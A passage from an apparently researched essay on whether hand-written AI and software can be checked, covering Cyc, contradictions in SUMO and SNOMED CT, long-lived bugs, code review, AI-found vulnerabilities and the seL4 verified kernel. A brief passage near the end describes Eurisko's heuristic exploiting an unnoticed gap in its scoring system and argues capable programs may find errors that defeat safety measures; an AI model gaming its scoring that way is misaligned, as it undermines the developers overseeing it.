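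Unlike a bare statistical link between the mutation and the disease, the trace here contains an intermediate claim that can be tested separately, so it is useful even to someone who doesn't fully trust Cyc. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of Cyc's chains passed such tests.

The Cleveland Clinic also worked with Lucid, a company that marketed Cyc, on finding patients for clinical studies. *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) described a plan in which doctors would type requests in English and the system would show the reasons for selecting each patient. A doctor could then reject a patient whom Cyc had chosen for a bad reason.

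People can also repair Cyc by editing it. Fred's case shows how this might work. Most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so anyone who knows the city and reads the argument for Basque will see which premise is false. Once someone corrects that assertion, the argument for Basque disappears and the one for Spanish wins. Nobody needs to retrain anything or understand the other 24 million assertions.

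Cycorp built tools to make editing safer. When a staff member enters an assertion, one tool flags existing assertions that seem to contradict it. Lenat and Marcus consider such conflicts useful because they often show that the two statements belong in different contexts, such as different years. Another tool helps people find the most general version of a statement that is still usually true. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" might become "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalizing further to "different objects share nothing" would make the statement false, since two objects can have the same owner or price.

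Early versions of Cyc needed such repairs. The only people in one version were acquaintances of Lenat's, so Cyc concluded that everyone in the world was his friend. A mistake like this is easy to notice and, with a trace, fairly easy to fix, but a wrong conclusion that sounds plausible is much harder to notice.

### What outsiders could check

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly, when he visited for a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning had fallen short of what was claimed for them. *CYC: Building HAL*, a page hosted by the University of New Mexico, adds that the system seemed somewhat unstable and immature, and was not what Pratt had been led to expect.

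People were still arguing about Pratt's report seven years later. In *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list discussion from 2001, one participant suggested that if Pratt wanted objective measures of progress, he should create some. Another replied that Pratt had been politely asking Lenat to stop making claims he couldn't support. Pratt's visit mainly tested what Cyc could do, and a single session with an early version is limited evidence even of that. But it suggests that an expert who had heard how many assertions Cyc contained, and what they were about, still couldn't tell which questions it could answer.

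Later researchers had few chances to examine Cyc more thoroughly. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2002 but withdrew it around 2017, and it never published the inference engine's source code. Most people therefore could not inspect most of the assertions, even though they were readable in principle. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to Cyc's goals but describes Cyc as closed, proprietary and complex, and suggests that this may be why the approach did not spread.

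Yuxi Liu reviewed decades of talks, articles and forum posts for *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) and concluded that the project had failed. Liu estimated its cost at $200 million and found no evidence that its commercial uses required anything beyond standard methods, such as expert systems and database search. According to Liu, most public material about Cyc disappeared around 2015, and Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, although Cycorp did enter Project Halo's chemistry exam, where the graders found its explanations the hardest to follow. Liu could find almost nothing about how the later inference engine worked, so Liu's history is better evidence of Cycorp's secrecy than of what its programmers understood.

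The most detailed description of the code comes from an anonymous Hacker News user, catpolice, who claimed to have worked at Cycorp for several years. The user described the code as by far the biggest mess they had ever seen. They said they had spent entire days looking through versions of whole systems that did many of the same things and were written as much as 20 years apart. Nothing indicated which versions still worked or which one programmers were supposed to use.

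The same user said that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from algorithms that programmers had written for a particular project, and that Lenat believed Cyc was deriving more of these answers from general principles than it was. When he was surprised that something was difficult, programmers with a deadline sometimes wrote special code to produce the answer he expected, and they didn't always tell him. If this account is true, Lenat, who knew Cyc best, was wrong about how it reached some of its conclusions.

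Nobody has confirmed this account, and a former employee may have had reasons to exaggerate. But catpolice also praised the staff and the engine's technical advances, and said that some customers found Cyc enormously valuable. Two other users in the discussion said they currently worked at Cycorp. One confirmed that the company used its own dialect of Lisp and translated it into Java, but neither addressed the complaints about duplicated code.

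Part of this account also matches what Lenat and Marcus say openly. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided all those steps. Their answers often led to a new module for that kind of problem. Cycorp considered this good engineering, and it may well have been, but a trace of readable assertions doesn't explain how a module solves a large part of a problem in one step. To check that step, someone would have to read the module's code, which was apparently much harder to follow than the knowledge base.

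### How one contradiction can prove anything

One wrong assertion among 24.5 million might seem harmless. In classical logic, though, a single contradiction is enough to prove any statement at all. Here is an invented knowledge base of three assertions, followed by three steps of reasoning:

```
1. No mammal lays eggs.                             (assertion)
2. The platypus is a mammal.                        (assertion)
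3. The platypus lays eggs.                          (assertion)
4. The platypus does not lay eggs.                  (from 1 and 2)
5. The platypus lays eggs, or Paris is in Japan.    (from 3)
6. Paris is in Japan.                               (from 4 and 5)
```

Step 5 is valid because an "or" statement is true whenever either part is true, and assertion 3 supplies the first part. Step 4 then rules out the first part, which leaves the second. The same method would prove that Paris is not in Japan. A trace would show six readable lines, and every step would follow the rules of logic.

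Most questions have nothing to do with the platypus, so a program may not run into the contradiction when answering them. Cyc also has some protection, because it can treat "mammals don't lay eggs" as a general rule with exceptions and can put incompatible statements in different contexts. Programs that use classical logic have no such protection, and their builders and users may not know that a contradiction is there.

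### Contradictions in SUMO and OpenCyc

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is a large hand-written knowledge base that anyone can download. In 2006 Horrocks and Voronkov, in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, reported tests of several versions with Vampire, a program that searches for logical proofs. Every version they tested contained contradictions. One involved ListFn, a function that makes a list out of whatever inputs it receives. In simpler words, these were the four statements responsible:

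```
1. ListFn always produces a value.
2. ListFn can take any number of inputs.
3. If a function can take any number of inputs,
   it has no fixed number of inputs.
4. If a function always produces a value,
   it has a fixed number of inputs.
```

The first three are fine, but the fourth is wrong, only because its author evidently wasn't thinking of functions like ListFn. In SUMO the requirement was one clause in a long definition, so a reader could easily have missed it. Vampire found the contradiction among about 5,000 formulas in 34.5 seconds with its automatic settings, and in a fifth of a second with the fastest settings.

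Another contradiction came from a knowledge base about terrorism with about 18,000 formulas. Someone had given two attacks the same name. One entry recorded no deaths and the other recorded two. These entries conflicted only because a third, more complicated formula implied that an attack could have only one death toll, which let Vampire derive that 0 equals 2. Vampire generated more than 60,000 formulas before finding this short proof. Most of its other proofs of contradictions were at least two pages long.

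SUMO's maintainers corrected the contradictions people reported, but others remained. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) tested a version with 55,588 formulas. People had believed this version was consistent until programs in a theorem-proving competition showed that it wasn't. The researchers chose a term, collected formulas related to it, and gave a theorem prover three seconds to look for a contradiction. They repeated this with many terms and several ways of choosing formulas, running 48,600 tests in all.

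The prover found contradictions in 653 of the tests. These contradictions came from 67 different sets of conflicting formulas, all of which included the same faulty definition of a union, the combination of two classes. The definition used the word "instance" where "member" was needed. When the researchers removed it, they found no more contradictions.

The definition as printed has another fault, which makes any two things equal. It says that U is the union of A and B *if and only if* a condition beginning "if A, B and U are all sets or classes, then..." is true. Suppose A is a rock, which is not a set or a class. The "if" part is then false, so the whole condition counts as true no matter what U is. Paris is therefore the union of the rock and B, and so is the Moon. Since both are equal to the same thing, Paris is the Moon. Changing "instance" to "member" would not prevent this. The software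 that translated SUMO for the prover may have introduced the fault, in which case someone who read only the original could not have found it.

Schulz and colleagues also found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc. One involved seven formulas, two of which were obviously wrong because they classed certain categories to do with time as types of geographical region. The other involved 20 formulas. In two of these, things that exist in time were mixed up with physical parts, but the researchers could not tell whether these two were the direct cause, even though they knew there was a mistake among the 20 and could read them all in a few minutes.

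The researchers found no contradiction when they ran the same kind of test on the Mizar Mathematical Library, a collection of definitions and theorems that mathematicians had written for a proof-checking program. They used 146,700 formulas, far more than in the SUMO test. Earlier experiments that took weeks on a 64-core computer had found no contradiction either. Mathematics is easier to state exactly than common sense, and Mizar checks people's proofs as they add them, while people writing SUMO could add a definition that merely looked right.

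### Wrong categories in SNOMED CT

In SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary for health records, simple errors of classification matter more than contradictions. According to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, SNOMED CT originated in a 1965 vocabulary for pathologists, and health care providers in more than fifty countries use it. It arranges medical terms in 19 hierarchies. The main link between terms is "is a", as in "viral pneumonia is a pneumonia". Researchers use these links to search health records, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*. A search for "pneumonia" can then find patients whose doctors entered only "viral pneumonia".

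In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) compared the structure of SNOMED CT with a formal scheme of basic categories. They found errors in the hierarchy, including some medical ones, and places where "is a" was mixed up with other relations, mostly "part of". They concluded that these errors interfered with formal reasoning.

A finger is "part of" a hand, but it is not a kind of hand. If someone records that a finger "is a" hand, a program with the rule "a hand has five fingers" will conclude that a finger has five fingers. It might also count patients who have lost a finger among those who have lost a hand. A person who reads the entry may not notice the mistake, because they know what a finger is and understand what the author meant, while the program has only the link.

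Alan Rector and colleagues documented wrong inferences of this sort in their 2011 paper *Getting the Foot Out of the Pelvis*. SNOMED CT's hierarchy had classified some problems of the foot as problems of the pelvis. No doctor would state that as a fact, but a program can infer it by following several links that each seemed reasonable to the person who added them.

### What a prover can find

People found many of these faults only because the knowledge bases were in formal logic. A theorem prover can't search an ordinary encyclopedia for contradictions, because the sentences have no exact logical form, and it can't search neural network weights either. When Vampire finds a contradiction, it prints the formulas responsible, so a person can repair them. Schulz and colleagues hoped that provers would eventually become fast enough to check every new statement as its author adds it, which would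 give SUMO something like routine software testing.

Provers are much better at finding a contradiction than at showing that none exists. In the SUMO tests, about 85% of the searches ran out of time. The researchers therefore described the repaired version as consistent only to the best of their knowledge.

Even a proof of consistency could be misleading. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, warned about attempts to translate SUMO and Cyc into simpler logics that provers can handle. A translation may be consistent without meaning the same thing as the original. A statement can also be false without contradicting anything. If the platypus knowledge base said only that the platypus is a reptile, a prover would find no contradiction, even though the platypus is a mammal.

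## Errors that survived expert reading of source code

Theorem provers could search SUMO for contradictions because it is written in formal logic. Most hand-written software, including Cyc's reasoning modules, is ordinary source code, which programmers check mainly by reading and testing. They routinely record who changed each line and when, so researchers can measure how long a mistake lasted.

### A wrong average

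Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a mistake in the version he had written for Java's standard library. In this line, "low" and "high" are the first and last positions that the program still has to consider:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Almost any reader would take this to be the average of the two positions. Jon Bentley did in *Programming Pearls* (1986), where he wrote that an equivalent line "sets m to the average of l and u".

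But Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps around to the negative end of the range, which amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296. Here is the result when low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000:

```
              correct value     value in the program
low + high    2,700,000,000       -1,594,967,296
mid           1,350,000,000         -797,483,648
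```

A list has no item at a negative position, so a Java program that tries to read one stops with an error. In C, the results are unpredictable.

The mistake affects only lists of more than about a billion items, and only some searches of those lists. In a list of 1.6 billion items, a search for something in the second half fails at its second step, when the program adds 800,000,000 to 1,599,999,999 and the sum exceeds the limit. Searches for items in the first half still work because their sums stay below the limit.

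Lists of that size were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book. He had proved his program correct and then tested it, but the proof evidently assumed that whole numbers have no upper limit. The mistake went unnoticed for two decades in the book and for about nine years in Java, where it eventually broke someone's program. Bloch had reason to be careful with binary search, because in the first algorithms lecture he attended as a doctoral student, Bentley asked the class to write one and most of the students got it wrong.

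The repair is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`. With the numbers above, the program halves 300,000,000 and adds the result to low, which gives 1,350,000,000 without ever exceeding the limit. Bloch also suggested a repair for C, but he had to replace it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard didn't guarantee it would work. (The replacement, as printed, has one closing parenthesis too many. A compiler would reject it immediately, so that slip is much less dangerous than the original one.)

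As with the sprinkler network, readers filled in what they already knew. The words "low", "high" and "mid" bring to mind ordinary arithmetic, in which the line is correct.

### TimSort

Bloch also adapted the sorting method TimSort for Java, according to the University of Groningen. Tim Peters had devised it in 2002 for the language Python, and by 2015 billions of computers and phones were using it. TimSort finds blocks of a list that are already in order and merges them. It records the lengths of the blocks waiting to be merged, and it is meant to keep each block longer than the next one and also longer than the next two combined.

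Suppose the waiting blocks have lengths of 100, 70, 20 and 15, which satisfies both rules. The program then finds a new block of 25:

```
100  70  20  15  25     20 is less than 15 + 25, so merge 20 and 15
100  70  35  25         70 is more than 35 + 25, and 35 is more than 25
```

The program now stops checking, because the last three lengths satisfy the rules. But 100 is less than 70 + 35, so the second rule no longer holds for the first block, which is too far back for the program to check.

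This matters because the Java version reserved space for the record on the assumption that both rules always hold. If they do, the lengths increase so quickly from the end of the record to the beginning that even a huge list can have only a few dozen blocks waiting. Certain large lists produced more blocks than the record had room for, and the program crashed.

The comments in the Java code state both rules, so readers knew what the code was meant to do. ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, reports that people had known about the bug since 2013, but CWI, a Dutch research institute, explains that an attempted repair was wrong. Stijn de Gouw, a researcher at CWI, came across the problem in 2015 while trying to prove that TimSort always sorts correctly. De Gouw and de Boer recall that they couldn't finish the proof and, on closer analysis, found this was because the program was broken.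 They also found the bug in the Python version. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), the paper on this work, gives a corrected version and a machine-checked proof that the crash can't happen in it.

### How long flaws last in large projects

A few mistakes in short, famous programs like binary search and TimSort don't show how common such mistakes are. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long security flaws lasted in 11 large projects written mostly in C or C++. Anyone can read the source code of these projects, and many experts have.

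The researchers estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 publicly listed flaws whose repairs they could find. For each flaw, they checked when programmers had last edited the lines that the repair changed, or the lines next to those it added. If the lines had different dates, the researchers took a weighted average. When they tested this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, but most of these errors cancelled out in large groups.

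The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was just under three. Projects differed a great deal, as this selection shows:

| Project | What it does | Average (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chromium | Basis of Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | Core of the Linux operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts internet connections | 7.1 | 6.9 |
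| Tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Up to about 5,000 days, the flaws' lifetimes fit an exponential curve well. On such a curve, a flaw's age doesn't affect its chance of being found, so one that had survived nine years of reading and testing would be about as likely to survive the tenth as a new flaw would be to survive its first. At the average lifetime of 1,501 days, programmers would find and repair about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, and about 9% of all flaws would last more than ten years. These figures cover only flaws that someone eventually found, and nobody knows how many others there were.

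Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flawed lines were younger on average than the code as a whole, and that in Chromium the gap was growing. They took this as a hint that the oldest parts of some projects might eventually become mostly free of such flaws.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, published through a venture capital firm, studied 125,183 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel. When kernel developers repair a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag that identifies the change that caused it, so Qu could compare the dates of the two changes. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years, 4.2% lasted more than ten, and the oldest lasted 20.7. Only about 28% of the kernel's repairs have the tag, and few of these bugs were publicly listed security flaws, which may be why the average is so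 much lower than the 4.7 years in the table.

Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, and calls this real progress. Some of it may be, but the 0% figure is almost certainly an artifact. Kernel developers adopted the tag only around 2013, so a bug introduced and fixed in 2010 would not be in the data.

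One of the bugs Qu describes lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and deletes the object when the count reaches zero. In 2006 a developer fixed a different bug, which could freeze the system, by removing a line that lowered one of these counts. After that, the kernel sometimes raised the count twice for the same object and lowered it only once, so it never deleted the object. The fix was to check whether the kernel had already counted the object. To reproduce the bug, a developer had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

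This is what Minsky feared from people who patch programs they only partly understand, though here an experienced developer made the patch. It was a sensible response to the problem he was working on. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a separate study of how security flaws arise, found that on average at least four changes contributed to creating each flaw. Someone who reviewed each change separately might find nothing wrong.

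The people who know a piece of code best seem to find its bugs sooner. In Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to Qu's analysis, bugs that the original author repaired had lasted 0.88 years on average, about a third as long as the others. Part of this gap must come from authors leaving the project, since someone who left years ago can't repair an old bug. Still, the gap is what one would expect if writing code gives people an understanding that is hard to get just by reading it.

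Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, lasted just over two years after its release in March 2012, which is short for a flaw in that project. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer then sent the message back. If the stated length was longer than the real message, OpenSSL filled the difference with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. A second developer had reviewed the code before its release and hadn't noticed that it never compared the two lengths. Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw, which became public in April 2014. The fix added little more than the missing comparison.

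Heartbleed and the 19-year-old kernel bug were both caused by a missing check, just as the cabinet program lacked a rule for a tape drive without a slot. A reader can understand every line of such code and still not notice what was left out.

### What code reviewers notice

Many teams practice code review, in which a second programmer must read each change before they add it to the program. When researchers asked programmers at Microsoft why they reviewed code, 44% of the 873 who answered gave finding defects as their main reason. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from 200 reviews. Only 78 comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those concerned simple slips in logic. Five were about security. Another 165 (29%) suggested improvements that wouldn't correct an error, including 52 about readability.

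Programmers at Microsoft said that finding defects required a better understanding of a code change than any other purpose of review. In interviews, they said that gaining this understanding was the hardest part of reviewing. Some admitted that when they didn't know the code well, they looked only for obvious bugs. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

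Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined nine reviews at an engineering-software company and 23 by students. About 20% of the company reviewers' findings and 13% of the students' were functional errors, which could make the program fail. More than 70% in both groups were maintenance problems, which made the code harder to understand or change. Many of these were about comments and names, so reviewers were working hard to keep individual parts of the code readable. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which covered more than 1,400 changes in two projects, also found about three maintenance problems for every functional error.

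These percentages don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer who found every error and also suggested a hundred better names would have a low percentage too. The programmers had also tested the code before the review, which must have removed some errors. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects.

Reviewers who share an assumption tend to miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each caught 60% of the errors would leave only about 6% if they missed errors independently, but would leave more if their misses overlapped. Many people read `(low + high) / 2` without noticing that the sum could overflow, probably because they each thought of numbers without an upper limit. Another reader with the same training would have done little to help catch the error.

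Reviewers who read a program's public source can also miss code that is only in the version people install. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, and gained permission to publish new releases. In February and March 2024, this person published two releases with a backdoor, a hidden way to get into computers that used them. Jia Tan disguised most of the hostile code as test data and put a script needed to activate it in the release packages but not in the public repository, where people would normally read the source. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. Because the backdoor was a deliberate deception, it is weak evidence of how well people understand code written in good faith.

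### Old flaws that AI models found

In 2026 AI models became good enough at reading code to find many flaws that people had missed. The AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their software before such models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have been auditing its code for security since 1996. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The developers have since repaired both flaws.

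Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. Anthropic says that 90.6% of these were real and that 62.4% were real and serious. According to the company's public count for the same day, quoted in a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of repairs for 97 of those flaws.

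The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", since developers had repaired so few of the flaws and Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent, that developers had repaired some flaws without announcing it, and that many maintainers were overloaded. The security company VulnCheck describes a maintainer who received five of the model's findings, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug but not a security flaw, and one was a real security flaw. Five findings are too few to refute Anthropic's percentages, but they show why the total of 23,019 is not a count of confirmed errors.

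Mozilla, which develops Firefox, provides stronger evidence because it had to repair what the model found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox 150 included repairs for 271 security flaws that the model found. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Mozilla repaired about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. One of the bugs was 20 years old. Another, in the code for a common element of web forms, was 15 years old. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it appeared only when unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided. Mozilla also listed a flaw in code that people inside and outside the company had already tested extensively with random inputs.

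Mozilla said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, Firefox's code was not beyond human understanding, and people had missed these flaws because expert attention is scarce. Firefox's users, however, had depended on what people actually read. Hand-written systems may also be easier to check from now on than the record of human reading suggests. An AI model can go through millions of lines that no person has time to read carefully, and a person can then confirm a reported error without searching for it.

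### What these errors imply for hand-written AI

The binary search error shows that people can read a line of code easily and still fail to predict what it will do. Everyone who read the line could say what it was meant to do, and those who knew Java also knew that its integers have a limit, but they still predicted the wrong result for a very long list.

The bug doesn't show that people failed to understand binary search, since Bentley and Bloch could correctly explain why the method works. Once somebody found the faulty line, changing it repaired the program without disturbing anything else. A neural network that gives a wrong answer usually has no single weight that someone could correct in this way. This is an advantage of hand-written systems, even though expert readers missed some of their bugs.

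Some repairs failed, including the first repair of TimSort and Bloch's first suggestion for C. Qu describes a kernel developer who added a missing check in 2024 even though he hadn't managed to make the program crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around the new check. But in each case people could say exactly what the repair should have done, so they could tell that it had failed.

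A hand-written AI might not even have a clear definition of the right answer. Everyone agrees that a search program should return the position of the item, but there is no comparable definition for Cyc's rule that people smile when something makes them happy, or for a doctor's rule about high TSH. When such a program gives a strange answer, its developers first have to decide whether it is an error. They can fix a wrong sum in the inference engine as precisely as Bloch fixed his average, but they can't fix most of the program's knowledge that precisely.

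An argument that a system is safe can also fail if the system has too many undetected errors. Suppose a large hand-written AI contains 1,000 of them, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being enough to defeat a safety measure by itself. The probability that at least one can do so is then about 63%. To reduce it to 1%, the developers would have to find all but about ten of the errors, or ensure that each one's chance was only about one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but 1,000 undetected errors in a large program seems plausible given what Mozilla found in Firefox.

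Ordinary software works despite many errors partly because most of them rarely matter. Hardly anyone searched a list of a billion items in 1997, for example. Rare errors matter much more when a program is searching for the cases that trigger them. Eurisko's designs exploited the rule about ships' crews, and its heuristic H59 exploited a gap in the scoring system that Lenat hadn't noticed. Neither exploit required understanding the rest of the system. A more capable program that searched for high scores or easy solutions could run into obscure errors far more often than ordinary use would suggest.

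Developers can add several layers of protection to a system so that one mistake isn't enough to cause serious harm. This worked fairly well in Firefox, where existing defenses blocked many of the attacks that Mozilla's AI tools attempted. But the layers have to fail independently, and counting them doesn't show whether they do. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

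## Methods that made some hand-written systems checkable

Many of the failures in XCON, SUMO and the Linux kernel came from parts that affected each other in ways nobody had written down. The standard remedy in programming is modular design, which divides a program into parts called modules. Each module has an interface, a statement of what it does for the rest of the program. Its inner workings stay hidden, so programmers can rely on the interface without reading the module's code.

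Dividing rules into modules can greatly reduce the reading needed to check a system. If 100,000 rules are split into 500 modules of 200 rules each, the pairs of rules within modules and the pairs of modules add up to about ten million, compared with five billion pairs of rules without modules. A maintainer working on a single module can ignore nearly all of those ten million. But this works only if the interfaces describe every way the modules affect each other.

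### When behavior leaks past an interface

In a hypothetical hospital system, one module looks up blood tests, and its interface specifies that it lists a patient's potassium results from the past week. A second module warns the doctor if the latest result is above 6.0.

The programmer of the second module tries out the first one and sees that the newest result always comes first, so the warning module checks only the first item on the list. Later, another programmer makes the lookup faster, and the oldest result now comes first. Here is what happens to a patient whose potassium was 4.1 on Monday and 6.2 on Thursday:

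```
                     list        first item   warning
before the change    6.2, 4.1       6.2         yes
after the change     4.1, 6.2       4.1         no
```

Both versions of the lookup module satisfy the interface, which doesn't specify the order. A reviewer who checked the faster version against the interface would therefore have approved it. Finding the mistake requires knowing how the lookup and warning modules work inside, which modular design was supposed to make unnecessary. Adding the order to the interface or having the warning module compare dates would fix the mistake.

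R1's rules were grouped into something like modules, but all the rules could read and change the same facts. In the cabinet example, this is why a new rule about disk drives could leave a tape drive without a slot.

### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Joshua Kroll of the University of California, Berkeley, was much more optimistic about understanding software than Minsky or Weizenbaum. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argued that "algorithms are fundamentally understandable pieces of technology". People build every system for some purpose and have reasons for thinking it is good enough to use. Others can therefore understand it by asking what it is for, how it works and why its makers rejected the alternatives, and by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects.

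Kroll's example of measurement is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica compared the program's scores with what later happened and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

If nobody can understand a system, Kroll blames the people who chose to build or use it that way, and is willing to call this malpractice. Kroll argues that complexity is no excuse, because aircraft are also complex and still come with strong guarantees of safety. But Kroll concedes that mathematical limits can make even ordinary software impossible to analyze unless its designers planned for analysis, and that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

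Kroll's argument about responsibility is good, but it makes "understandable" a much easier standard to meet. XCON passes his test because DEC knew what it was for and measured how often it was right, yet its maintainers still couldn't tell what a new rule would disturb. The argument also applies to neural networks, so it doesn't favor hand-written systems. For those systems, its most useful advice is to copy safety-critical engineering, in which designers begin by stating properties that must always hold.

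### From specification to proof

Formal verification goes further and proves such a property mathematically. People first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here is one for a program that picks the larger of two numbers:

```
Specification:  The result is at least a, at least b,
                and equal to a or b.
Program:        if a > b, return a; otherwise return b
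```

The proof has two cases. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which also meets them. Together the cases cover every possible input. Testing all of the roughly 18 quintillion pairs of 32-bit integers at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

For a real program, people or machines write the proof in a formal language, and software called a proof checker checks every step. The result still depends on assumptions, for example that the processor compares numbers correctly.

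A proof of correctness also depends on the specification. Suppose a program should return the larger of two signed 32-bit integers, a and b. Its specification should require a result that is at least a, at least b, and equal to a or b. If the specification's author forgot the last condition, a program that always returned 2,147,483,647, the largest such integer, would satisfy it, and the checker would accept a proof that the program was correct.

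### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of memory and how they communicate. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and took about 200,000 lines, or roughly 27 for each line of code it covered.

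Gerwin Klein, who worked on the project, described the method in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed one of how it should do it. They proved that the detailed specification follows the abstract one and that the C code follows the detailed one. Together these proofs show that the code does only what the abstract specification allows. This rules out reading past the end of a block of memory, the kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed.

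The work took about 25 person-years, with about 12 spent on the kernel proof and most of the rest on tools and libraries. Klein put the cost at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, or less than $350 for the kernel proof alone. He compared this with $1,000 per line for a conventional high-level security certification that gives weaker assurance.

The finished seL4 proof was too large for anyone on the team to keep in their head, and Klein thought checking it by hand would have given no real confidence in it. He wrote that to trust it, people need to examine only the top-level specification and the model of the C language at the bottom. The team made seL4 verifiable without making it simple enough for one person to understand fully.

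seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The proof assumes that the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory, which some network cards and disk controllers can do. A separate proof that secrets can't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. For some processors, the team no longer has to trust the compiler, because automatic tools check its output against the C code.

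These exclusions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a failure to meet the specification in verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and others in its multiprocessor versions. The project is describing its own product, but the contrast is convincing because similar people wrote both kinds of code. The project also cites outside researchers who spent six years of computer time trying to make CompCert, a verified C compiler, produce wrong code. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested that showed no such errors.

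Kernels are hard to verify because their parts depend heavily on each other. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier in this respect, but still considered it infeasible to prove millions of lines of code fully correct. He proposed using the kernel to isolate the large parts, so that nobody would have to verify them.

His example was a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never pass information between them. A copy of Linux, with about a million lines of code, handles the connection. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts down that copy, wipes what it had access to and starts a fresh one. Keeping the networks separate doesn't depend on Linux being free of mistakes or even malicious code, because the kernel never lets one copy reach both networks. The team hadn't yet proved that the detailed design matched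 its simplified model, but the design shows how a designer could make one property of a huge program checkable. The kernel enforces the interface here, whereas in the potassium example the interface was only a statement that programmers could overlook.

### Proofs that AI models write

Until recently, such projects were rare because writing proofs took so much labor. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof in four days that February.

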